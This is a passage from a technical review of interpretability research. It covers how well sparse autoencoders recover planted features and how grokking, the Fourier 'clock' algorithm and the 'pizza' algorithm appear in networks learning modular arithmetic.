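The SAE with the worst reconstruction recovered every feature, while the one with the best reconstruction recovered the fewest. With 13 active atoms in 8 dimensions, an SAE can rebuild the same activation in many ways. With 4 it has far fewer options, and atoms along the true directions become the efficient choice. Choosing *k* by reconstruction loss would have selected the value that recovered the fewest features. The network was the same throughout, so the change from failure to success came entirely from *k*. Recovery rose across the four values without an obvious jump.

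SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the entries showed the same trade-off in Bal's experiment. At about 4 active atoms, they recovered 77% of the features, fewer than the top-*k* SAE did. They also understated how strongly features were present. When Bal kept each SAE's active atoms but recomputed the best strengths for them, the strengths rose by 22.5% on average in the penalized SAE and hardly changed in the top-*k* SAE.

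Bal later retrained the same configuration with fully deterministic computation, and the SAE with *k* = 13 recovered 18 of the 22 features, up from an average of between 2 and 3. He attributes the change to the new runs converging to different weights, but a difference this large weakens the comparison, because the earlier figure for *k* = 13 may not be typical.

Larger tests also show that the SAEs that reconstruct activations best are not always the ones that best recover the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. To make the features more realistic, they made some far more common than others, arranged many in hierarchies, and had about 34 active at once. None of the five SAE designs they compared recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first few atoms must be able to reconstruct the activation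 without the rest, aligned best with the true features despite poor reconstruction. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which repeatedly choose the atom that best fits what remains unexplained, reconstructed well by fitting the interference between features without learning the features.

Whether an SAE recovers known features can depend on its design. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, only a top-*k* SAE recovered nearly all of the 3,200 planted features when they were equally common. When the features' frequencies varied, every design found only the most common ones. Plascencia's result is therefore strong evidence about plain SAEs on his data but weak evidence about other designs.

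### Ideal minimizers and trained autoencoders

The missing features in Plascencia's experiment were probably still present in the activations. With 8 of 256 features active, the formula *E* log(*n*/*E*) from compressed sensing gives about 28 as the number of dimensions needed to recover them, and the activations had 64. A decoder that knew the directions could probably have read the features, so the failure lies in how the SAE learned its dictionary and codes.

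The theorem that predicts merging also describes a different procedure from the one Plascencia ran. It assumes exact coding, in which an optimizer searches for the best code for each activation separately, whereas a trained SAE has to produce every code with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. The theorem covers two features, while the experiment had 256, a finite sample and an optimizer that might not reach the lowest possible loss. Plascencia has not determined which of these differences matters and plans a comparison with exact coding.

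A rough calculation suggests that the encoder is at least part of the reason. Suppose the SAE had the true dictionary and estimated each feature's strength by projecting the activation onto its direction. The other active features would add interference with a standard deviation of about 0.54, while the true strengths lie between 1 and 2. A threshold high enough to zero out the roughly 248 inactive features would also zero out many active ones. A trained encoder could do somewhat better, but if it still made sizeable errors, a dense code with almost no error would have a lower loss than the true features at penalties as small as 0.01. In that case, more training would not help, because the diffuse solution would be close to the best available.

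The phase diagram for trained SAEs can therefore differ from the one for ideal minimizers, even with the same data and λ. A predicted border between recovery and merging could be correct for exact coding, yet an auditor using a trained SAE might find neither recovery nor merging on either side of it.

### Matched atoms that never fire

A high cosine shows that an atom points in the right direction, but not that it becomes active when the feature is present, because activation depends on the encoder, which has its own weights. Bal tested activation by presenting each of the 22 features alone, 500 times, and recording whether its best-matching atom fired. He also set the atom's entry to zero and measured how much the toy model's output for that feature dropped, compared with the change in the model's other outputs.

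In the SAE with *k* = 13, which Bal treats as degraded, 17 of the 22 matched atoms never fired, compared with 2 of 22 in the SAE with *k* = 4. For the typical feature in the better SAE, removing its matched atom changed the intended output about 169 times as much as the other outputs.

Of the 17 features in the degraded SAE whose atoms never fired, only one had passed the recovery test, with a cosine of 0.92, although Bal's abstract describes all 17 as having passed. The other 16 were poor matches to begin with, so it is unsurprising that their atoms never fired. The deterministic rerun gives a fairer estimate of how often the recovery test is misleading. In that run, the atoms never fired for 3 of the 18 recovered features in the degraded SAE and 2 of the 22 in the good one.

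Those two failures had cosines above 0.999, and each involves a pair of features that the toy model stores in opposite directions. For example, one atom of the SAE points along feature 1, which is opposite feature 8. Bal's score ignores the sign, so the atom also counts as a nearly perfect match for feature 8. But the encoder passes only positive values, so the atom fires every time feature 1 is present and never for feature 8. If the SAE represents feature 8 at all, it uses other atoms, which the audit did not examine. A score that takes the sign into account, like the one in MAIS-O43, would not have matched this atom to feature 8.

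The atom can still be used for steering. When Bal forced it to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, the output for feature 8 rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. A successful steering experiment therefore does not prove that a monitor could use the same atom to detect the feature.

Bal also ran the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. He estimated directions for 83 concepts from example sentences and lowered the required cosine to 0.5 because the estimates were rough. Seven concepts passed, but the atom matched to one of them never fired. Seven concepts are too few to estimate how often this happens, but checking whether an atom fires on known examples is quick and would have caught every one of these cases.

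### Feature absorption and a predicted boundary

Some atoms fire for most examples of a concept but miss particular ones. Chanin et al. (2024), in *A Is for Absorption*, found this in a task about which letter a token starts with, where they knew the right answer for every token. An atom that seemed to represent "starts with S" did not fire on certain words that start with S. They call this feature absorption, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not remove it.

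Absorption arises because the SAE's training rewards codes with few active atoms. A sentence about a dog contains both the general feature "animal" and the specific feature "dog". Representing them with separate atoms takes two entries in the code, but one entry is enough if the "dog" atom also includes the "animal" direction. The "animal" atom then fires for every animal except dogs. A monitor built on that atom would miss dogs, and the atom's label would not show this. A related problem affects SAEs with fewer atoms than true features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that these SAEs mix correlated features together, and they trace the cause to the reconstruction loss.

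Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derived a boundary for a type of absorption in which a single atom replaces a whole family of features. In their model, a family shares a parent direction *v* of unit length, and child *i* has the direction

*u*ᵢ = *v* + α*r*ᵢ.

The vectors *r*ᵢ have unit length and are perpendicular to *v* and to each other, and α sets how distinct the children are. When *k* children are active, the activation is *kv* plus α times the sum of their *r*ᵢ. The loss for a code is its squared error plus λ for each active atom.

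A dictionary of child atoms rebuilds this activation exactly and costs λ*k*. A dictionary with only the parent atom uses one entry but loses everything specific to the children, so it costs λ + α²*k*. The parent atom is cheaper when λ exceeds

λ_c = α²*k*/(*k* − 1).

With α = 0.5, the boundary is at 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five, and it approaches α² = 0.25 as the number of active children grows. With only one child active, the parent atom is never the better choice.

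Zhang and colleagues checked the formula on 30 combinations of family size and α. The number of active children varied from sample to sample, and the formula used the most common number. The penalty at which the parent atom gave a lower loss for half of the samples was within 5.3% of the prediction in every case. This check compared the calculated losses of the two dictionaries without training an SAE, so the close agreement mostly confirms the algebra. When they trained top-*k* SAEs on 16 combinations, the crossover came within one step of the predicted *k* in 12 of them. The four exceptions were all in families of 16 children, where the SAEs kept a parent atom alongside atoms for the differences between children.

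The evidence from real SAE dictionaries is more indirect. Zhang and colleagues tested published SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, on families of nouns from WordNet. Their preregistered test looked at which atom responded most strongly to each word. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the estimated boundary but found +0.41. They traced the failed prediction to an effect of family size.

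They then developed a different measure, which compares how well the SAE's atoms match the parent direction with how well they match the child directions. The match to the parent should be relatively weaker in families with a higher boundary. They chose the measure using 50 families, then tested it unchanged on new ones. After controlling for family size, the correlations were −0.605 for 75 families at layer 6 and −0.914 for 41 families at layer 11. The results did not reproduce in families assembled from unrelated words.

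Testing on new families makes the correlations unlikely to be accidental. However, the two layers needed different ways of estimating the parent direction, and the controls did not match word frequency and several other properties at the same time. Zhang and colleagues also used family size in place of the number of active children, and they did not vary λ, which the published SAEs do not have. The correlations therefore support a predicted ordering of families but do not show whether real SAEs change abruptly at λ_c.

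Plascencia found no merged atoms, but this does not contradict either study of absorption, because an SAE could pass one of the three tests and fail another. He looked for one atom that combines a parent's direction with a child's. Zhang and colleagues predict when a shared direction replaces several children, while Chanin et al. measured whether an atom skips some of the examples it should cover.

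### When recovery is possible

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding and has no bias or sparsity penalty. The paper shows that such an SAE can have exactly the right atoms and still compute the wrong strengths for them.

In one of their examples, a feature with strength 0.5 has a dimension to itself, and two others with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 share a dimension in opposite directions. On the shared dimension, the activation contains only their difference, 0.2. The SAE assigns the three features strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the weakest feature appears strongest and the feature with strength 0.8 is missing.

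Neither error can occur when only one feature is active, because nothing interferes with it. Cui and colleagues prove that this SAE recovers every feature in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input with any active feature has exactly one. In a simulation with 200 features in 20 dimensions, each atom responded to fewer features as the inputs became sparser, which fits the theorem.

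The proof assumes that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. This is a strong restriction, since a space of *d* dimensions has room for at most 2*d* such directions. Plascencia's 256 features in 64 dimensions are twice the maximum of 128. The theorem also describes a limit, so it does not establish how sparse the features must be for an SAE to succeed in practice.

Sparsity may still help explain why Bal's best SAE succeeded where Plascencia's failed. In Bal's toy model, about 70% of inputs had at most one of the 22 represented features active. In Plascencia's data without nesting, the figure is about 0.3%. The two experiments also differ in size and type of SAE, so separating these causes would require running top-*k* SAEs on the MAIS-O43 data while varying how often the features occur.

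## Grokking and the phase diagram of modular arithmetic

In the experiments with planted features, researchers knew what a tool should find because they had generated the data. Modular arithmetic allows a similar check on networks that develop their own solution, because researchers have worked out the algorithm that many of these networks learn. They have also mapped the border between networks that generalize and those that only memorize.

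### The task and the original observation

Addition modulo *p* wraps around after *p* − 1, as hours do on a clock. With *p* = 113, for example, 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums. The network trains on part of the table and has to fill in the rest. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so at the start it has no information about which numbers are neighbours.

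In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on various such tables. In their best-known run, the network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted that half almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization grokking.

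The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. For one operation, when the network saw 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data to generalize as it did with most other changes to training. The best-known run used no weight decay, because Power and colleagues wanted to show how late generalization can begin.

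### Four phases of learning

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, sorted training runs into four phases. Their toy model represents each number by a learned list of numbers, its embedding, adds the two embeddings and passes the result to a decoder, which produces the answer. They kept the embeddings' learning rate fixed and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. The accuracy criteria apply within the first 100,000 steps:

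| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% | Validation accuracy above 90% | Position in the toy model's diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes, less than 1,000 steps later | Decoder learns somewhat more slowly than the embeddings |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes, at least 1,000 steps later | Between comprehension and memorization |
| Memorization | Yes | No | Fast decoder, little weight decay |
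| Confusion | No | No | Fast decoder, strong weight decay |

These phases are defined by chosen cutoffs, so the borders between them need not be phase transitions in the physical sense. Power and colleagues' best-known run counts as memorization by these criteria, because it had barely begun to generalize after 100,000 steps. Part of the border between memorization and grokking therefore depends on how long the experimenter trains the model.

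Too little data can also create a border that more training does not remove. Suppose a network doing ordinary addition has learned that 6 + 8 = 14. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8, the decoder will also answer 5 + 9 correctly. Each pair of training examples with the same answer pushes their embeddings towards equal sums, and enough pairs force the embeddings onto an evenly spaced line. For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues calculated that the training data begin to determine this line when they cover about 40% of the addition table. Trained networks developed ordered embeddings at about the same fraction.

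Liu and colleagues found ordered embeddings only in the comprehension and grokking phases. In a transformer learning addition modulo 53, they plotted the two directions in which the embeddings varied most. The embeddings showed no order in this plot while the network was only memorizing, but formed a circle when it generalized. They caution that such a plot can miss structure. Some of the final order was already visible in the untrained embeddings when they projected them onto the directions found at the end of training.

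### The Fourier algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible input pairs with a weight decay of 1. It generalized after around 10,000 epochs, each a single update on all the training data.

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them as angles. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* has the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. The embedding stores the sine and cosine of this angle. The attention layer and the neurons after it combine the two inputs through identities such as

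cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*) cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*) sin(*w*ₖ*b*).

The last step gives every candidate answer *c* a score that is approximately a weighted sum of cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

For example, the answer to 60 + 70 is 17. At frequency 14, the angles of 60 and 70 are about 156° and 242°. They add up to 398°, the same direction as 38°, which is the angle of 17. The wrong answer 25 has an angle of 35°, so it scores 0.998 at this frequency, almost as high as the correct answer. At frequency 35, however, 25 scores −0.990. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, 17 scores 5, while the wrong answers 25 and 33 score about 1.4 and 2.6. The correct answer scores highest because it is the only one at which all five waves peak.

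Several tests support this description. A sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the scores, the network did worse than chance, and when they removed everything else instead, its loss fell by 70%.

When trained on at least 60% of the table, the transformer generalized immediately, and Nanda and colleagues found that it used the same Fourier algorithm as the networks that grokked. The border between comprehension and grokking therefore concerns when a network generalizes, and the same analysis works on fully trained networks from both sides. However, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites evidence that models without attention can use algorithms that do not rely on the Fourier algorithm's trigonometric identities.

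### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues turned their removal tests into two progress measures, which track the algorithm during training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output scores. Excluded loss is its loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed from the scores. Removing a few frequencies should raise the loss only slightly in a network that has memorized the table, but a lot in one that relies on the Fourier algorithm.

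These measures divide the run into three periods. During memorization, up to epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss both fall, so the network is fitting the data without the key frequencies. During circuit formation, which lasts until epoch 9,400, training and test loss barely change, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall as the network gradually shifts to the Fourier algorithm. During cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removes the memorized solution and test loss suddenly drops. The network has therefore largely learned the algorithm before test accuracy jumps.

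An auditor watching this run could have anticipated the change only by knowing what to look for. The key frequencies differ between random seeds, and Nanda and colleagues identified them from the finished network. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive progress measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues suggest calculating excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest value. This doesn't require the finished network, but it still assumes that the algorithm uses Fourier frequencies.

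### The same analysis on a network that only memorized

When Nanda and colleagues trained the transformer without weight decay, it memorized the training sums and never generalized. Its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the Fourier circuit never formed. This negative result is correct, but it does not explain how the network stores the memorized sums. The measures treat memorization as whatever remains after removing the key frequencies. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) make a similar division, isolating the trigonometric part of the output and hypothesizing that only one other family of circuits, the memorizing one, matters for the loss.

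The published curve for the network without weight decay shows only one seed, and the standard run lasted 40,000 epochs. Power and colleagues' network, also trained without weight decay, generalized well after that point. A longer run might have ended differently, so this result does not establish a permanent phase boundary at zero weight decay.

A network that memorized the training sums and one that generalized can both score 100% on those sums, but their accuracy on new sums differs greatly. An auditor with fresh test data could tell them apart without an interpretability tool, so the memorization border is a weak test of whether tools can fail without warning.

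Networks trained with dropout come closer to a proper test. Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training, and Nanda and colleagues used it in place of weight decay. Networks with a dropout rate of 0.5 reached more than 99.95% test accuracy, like those with weight decay, but the Fourier pattern in their embeddings was much less concentrated. Their Gini coefficients, which measure concentration from 0 to 1, were between 0.20 and 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for networks trained with weight decay. A sum of cosines still explained 86 to 89% of the variation in the dropout networks' output scores.

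A researcher who looked only for a sparse pattern in the embeddings could therefore have missed an algorithm that is visible in the output scores. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the dropout networks needed more training, or that dropout forces networks to store information redundantly. The experiment included only three such networks and two values of dropout, which is too few to show whether the change is abrupt.

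### Tools applied before and after the transition

Few experiments run the same interpretability tool on a network before and after it groks. Most of these use circuit analysis or a summary statistic of the weights. There seem to be no comparable tests of sparse autoencoders or probes.

Two circuit studies describe the change differently. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) finds that a dense subnetwork controls behaviour before the transition and a sparse, largely separate one controls it afterwards. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) compares small transformers at memorization and after grokking and finds no switch between modules. Attention already has the largest role at memorization, and the network then recodes the existing circuit to work on new inputs. Both findings could be true if different neurons take over within the same modules. Either way, a circuit found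 at memorization may be a poor guide to how the network works later.

Summary statistics can mislead if researchers measure them too soon. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix, roughly the number of directions the matrix uses substantially. At grokking, the rank was 3 to 5 times its final value in simple feedforward networks and 1.3 to 1.5 times in transformers. It kept falling for at least 10,000 steps in the feedforward networks.

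Truong's comparison of networks whose weights were held to slightly different total sizes shows how this could hide a border. At the transition, two neighbouring settings had effective ranks of about 46 and 48. After long training, the first was still at about 42 and never fully generalized, while the second fell to about 12. A researcher who stopped at the transition would have seen almost no difference between them.

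The timing also depends on the network and the measure. Adding layer normalization, which rescales the activations, to an otherwise identical transformer reduced the share of compression completed by the time of grokking from 87% to 25%. Truong also cites an experiment by Sivasankar in which a measure of Fourier structure reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. One tool could therefore correctly show that the new structure has formed while another correctly shows that the old one remains.

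### Lazy and rich training

Several theories of grokking link it to the size of the weights. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes it to a mismatch between the training and test loss at large weights. A network quickly finds a solution with large weights that fits only the training data, then slowly moves to smaller weights that also fit the test data. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports counterexamples in which networks grokked without weight decay while the total size of their weights increased.

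Kumar and colleagues explain grokking by a delay in learning features. When the weights *w* stay close enough to their starting values *w*₀, the network's output on an input *x* is approximately

*f*(*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · (*w* − *w*₀).

The gradient ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) measures how the output changes when each weight changes slightly. In lazy training, this gradient stays nearly fixed, so the network fits the data by combining features it had at random initialization. In rich training, the gradient changes and the network develops new features.

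Multiplying the output by a factor α moves the network between the two regimes. If α is large, the weights need to change by only about 1/α to fit the data. The first term that the linear approximation neglects is proportional to α times the square of that change, so it is also about 1/α. With α = 100, the error is about a hundredth of the change in the output. If α is small, the weights have to move further and the network has to change its features.

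Lazy training can fit a training set and still generalize badly if the initial features suit the task poorly. Kumar and colleagues showed this with a target that depends on the square of a single direction in a *D*-dimensional input. A lazy network needs on the order of *D*² examples to learn it, or about 10,000 when *D* is 100, while a rich network can need only on the order of *D*, or about 100. With a training set between these two sizes, a network that starts lazily can fit the training data first and generalize only later, when it learns the right feature.

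The delay grew continuously with α and disappeared when α was small enough. Kumar and colleagues also made grokking gradually disappear in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied by changing only α. This is strong evidence that the rate of feature learning controls the delay. It also counts against a sharp border between comprehension and grokking.

Lazy training is a particular problem for interpretability tools because it leaves the hidden activations close to those of a random network. A sparse autoencoder trained on these activations would mostly describe random features. The network therefore resembles a null control, even though it has learned through small, coordinated changes to many weights.

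At any finite width, the change from lazy to rich training is smooth, but it can become a phase transition in the limit of infinite width. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) describes this change with a richness exponent *r* between 0 and 1/2. In a layer of width *n*, the size of the activations grows as √*n* and the size of their change in a training step grows as *n*^*r*, so the relative change is proportional to *n*^(*r* − 1/2). The relative change does not depend on width when *r* = 1/2, but when *r* = 1/4 it falls from about 0.1 at a width of 10,000 to 0.01 at a width of 100 million, ignoring constant factors. In the infinite limit, training is rich only at *r* = 1/2 and lazy at every smaller value.

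### Grokking as a first-order transition

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) predicts a sharp change in networks trained to equilibrium. Its theory compares networks that differ in the amount of data, the width or the noise added during training, rather than following a single network over time.

In the simpler example, a "student" network learns a function with a linear and a cubic part from a "teacher". The order parameter is the overlap between a hidden neuron's weights and the teacher's direction. With little data or much noise, every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. With more data or less noise, new minima of the objective function appear at overlaps of about +1 and −1, and some neurons move to them. In this mixed phase, specialized and unspecialized neurons coexist, like droplets of water in vapour. Eventually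 all the neurons specialize.

Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes. Larger networks began to learn the cubic part more abruptly, at a noise variance of around 0.18, which is evidence of a phase transition. The networks learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas a network with fixed features would need about 500,000.

For modular addition, the evidence comes from solving the theory's equations. With *p* = 401, the mixed phase begins when the noise variance falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. The error falls by 30% within that range. The calculation uses a special form of weight decay that simplifies the mathematics. It explains how Fourier features can appear abruptly, but not why test accuracy lags behind training accuracy, because it uses the full addition table and holds out no sums.

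In the mixed phase, some neurons in a network have specialized and others have not. A researcher who uses a tool to examine a few individual neurons could therefore conclude either that the network has learned the feature or that it has not. The researcher would need to estimate the fraction of specialized neurons.

The theory is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' smooth change in the delay because it concerns finished networks, whereas their result concerns how long networks take to generalize. Researchers still disagree about whether grokking is a phase transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) notes that some compare it to the slow relaxation of glass, and warns that a delay followed by a rapid change does not establish which kind of transition occurred.

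### Two new maps of the border

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, mapped the border on a larger grid. The sweep covered 384 settings of feedforward networks learning addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97, with different widths, amounts of data, learning rates and weight decays. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalized within 150,000 steps. Among these, the time to generalize followed roughly

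*T* ∝ *H*^(−0.27) *D*^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64),

where *H* is the width, *D* the fraction of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data made generalization about four times faster, while doubling the width made it only about 1.2 times faster. The formula explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of *T*.

Kataria reports a sharp border at a weight decay of about 1 and claims that lower values suppress generalization however long training lasts. Nearly all networks generalized at or above this border. Fewer than 60% did at a weight decay of 0.1, but those successes contradict the claim that suppression is complete.

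The step limit could account for many of the failures. According to the formula, reducing weight decay from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the time to generalize by about 4.4. A network that would generalize after 40,000 steps at a weight decay of 1 would need about 175,000 at 0.1, and would count as a failure. The sweep also included only four values of weight decay, each about three times the last, and usually one seed per setting. The reported border stayed near 1 at all three widths, but the grid is too coarse to show whether it narrowed.

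In 14 runs with a clear delay between memorization and generalization, Kataria found that the weights shrank during the delay, typically to 42% of their total size at memorization. This fits the account in *Omnigrok*, but every run used weight decay, which shrinks weights anyway, so the result does not rebut Kumar and colleagues' counterexamples.

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, focus on the data instead. They consider two regions of weight space, one where training loss is low and one where validation loss is low. A network groks if it enters the training region first and only later reaches the part that overlaps with the validation region. Learning rate and weight decay affect the network's route, but the data and the architecture determine the regions. This extends the mismatch described in *Omnigrok* without tying it to the size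 of the weights.

Part of this explanation restates the observation, since a network that fits only the training data must lie outside the overlap. Its prediction about how to split the data is more informative. Addition gives the same answer for *a* + *b* and *b* + *a*, so Tian and colleagues put both versions of each sum in the training set or both in the test set, while still training on half the table. In ten runs with different seeds and splits, the networks no longer grokked.

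The split matters because it changes how many distinct sums the network sees. A random half of the table covers about 75% of the sums in at least one order, while the symmetric split covers only 50%. When Tian and colleagues gradually made the split more random, clear grokking returned at 65–68% coverage. With fully random splits of different sizes, it appeared at 64–70%. Coverage therefore predicted the border better than the number of training examples did.

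This threshold cannot be universal. By the same formula, the 30% training sets that Nanda and colleagues used covered only about 51% of the sums, yet their networks generalized. Nanda and colleagues used a weight decay of 1, whereas Tian and colleagues used none in the split experiment. The architectures also differed, but weight decay might restore grokking even with the symmetric split.

Tian and colleagues also swept learning rate and weight decay while enlarging a table of powers modulo 1997. As the table grew, memorization disappeared and comprehension became more common. Grokking did not appear at any table size with this modulus, but it did appear at intermediate sizes with modulus 997. They count a run as comprehension if validation accuracy is at least 50% when training accuracy reaches 95%, so their phase boundaries do not exactly match those of Liu and colleagues. The number of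 updates also fell from 150,000 for the smallest table to about 62,000 for the largest, which may have caused some slow-learning runs to be classified as confusion.

The symmetric split also made it possible to test the Fourier interpretation on networks that failed to generalize. A few frequencies still stood out in their weights, although much less than in networks that had grokked. A researcher looking only for prominent frequencies could take this as partial progress, even though validation accuracy stayed low. To identify the regime from Fourier structure, a researcher would need to know how strong that structure gets in networks that only memorize.

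## Networks that reach the same accuracy by different algorithms

An auditor can find the memorization border using only fresh test data. Networks that all add correctly by different methods are a harder test for interpretability tools. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) produced such networks by varying the width of a small transformer and how far its attention depends on the input. Some networks used the Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. Others used a procedure they call the pizza.

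### Two ways to add on a circle

Both algorithms place the numbers evenly around a circle. With 12 numbers, as on a clock face, neighbours are 30° apart, and the number *a* has the embedding *E*ₐ = (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) with *w* = 30°. Modulo 12, the sums 1 + 3, 0 + 4, 6 + 10 and 5 + 11 all give 4, which is at 120°.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles. This requires products such as cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*), which attention can compute because it multiplies embeddings by weights that depend on the embeddings. All four sums give the same point on the circle, at 120°. The score for a candidate answer *c* is cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

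The pizza needs no products. It takes the midpoint of the two embeddings:

(*E*ₐ + *E*_b)/2 = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

For 1 + 3, the midpoint lies at 60°, half the angle of the answer. For 6 + 10, it lies on the opposite side of the centre, at 240°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 4 fall on this line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices, which explains the name.

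The network then has to double the angle, so that 60° and 240° both become 120°. Ordinary ReLU neurons can do this, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. From a midpoint (*x*, *y*), the network can compute

|*x*| − |*y*| and (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2.

For 1 + 3, the midpoint is (0.43, 0.75) and the result is about (−0.32, 0.61), which has an angle of 117°, nearest to the angle for 4. In a network without attention, Zhong and colleagues traced this step through the weights and found that 44 neurons together compute it for a single circle.

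Doubling the angle does not restore the length of the midpoint, so the pizza's score is approximately |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The extra factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are:

| Sum | Clock: combined point | Pizza: midpoint | Clock's score for 4 | Pizza's score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 120°, length 1 | 60°, length 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 + 4 | 120°, length 1 | 60°, length 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
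| 6 + 10 | 120°, length 1 | 240°, length 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 + 11 | 120°, length 1 | at the centre | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 5 and 11 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre and every answer scores zero. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks to add modulo 59. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. The networks make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

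### Two measures

Zhong and colleagues needed an automatic way to sort hundreds of networks. Their first measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how the score for an answer responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. It is the cosine similarity of the two gradient vectors, averaged over 100 random combinations of inputs and answer. In an ideal pizza, the score depends only on *E*ₐ + *E*_b, so the gradients are identical and the measure is 1. In an ideal clock with one circle, the gradients have angles *w*(*c* − *b*) and *w*(*c* − *a*). Their similarity is cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)), which averages to zero over all input pairs.

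The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the scores for correct answers. The researcher groups the input pairs by their difference *a* − *b*, takes the standard deviation of the scores within each group, averages these, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. An ideal pizza gives 0 because the difference alone determines the score. A high value means the difference explains little of the variation in scores. An ideal clock gives every correct answer the same score, so the ratio would be undefined. The measure works on real clocks because their scores vary somewhat with *a* + *b*, a variation Zhong and colleagues had not expected.

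Their typical pizza network had a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17. Their typical clock network had 0.33 and 0.85.

### The sweep and its boundary

To move gradually between the two architectures, Zhong and colleagues replaced the table of attention weights *M* with

α*M* + (1 − α)*J*,

where *J* is a table of ones and α is the attention rate. At α = 1 the network is a standard transformer. At α = 0 the weights are the same for every input, so the attention layer can only add embeddings. They drew α at random between 0 and 1, first at a fixed width of 128 and then with widths between 32 and 512. They kept only the runs that reached 100% accuracy on the held-out sums.

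Networks mostly used the pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the clock algorithm at high ones. The attention rate at which clocks became more common rose almost linearly with width. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, whose weights remain single numbers. If so, a wide enough network should use the pizza algorithm even with full attention. After several tries, they found one that did, at a width of 1,024.

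Zhong and colleagues call the transition sharp in their introduction but continuous in their results, and the evidence fits "continuous" better. They expect some networks to be hybrids, in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas. To draw the boundary between the two algorithms, they sorted the networks by whether gradient symmetricity exceeded 0.98 and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6, then fit a logistic regression, which produces a line even when the underlying change is gradual. Width moved the boundary, but they did not measure whether it also made the transition steeper, so the sweep doesn't show whether this is a phase transition or a crossover.

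The map also leaves out most of the networks. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later work.

### Carrying an explanation from one network to another

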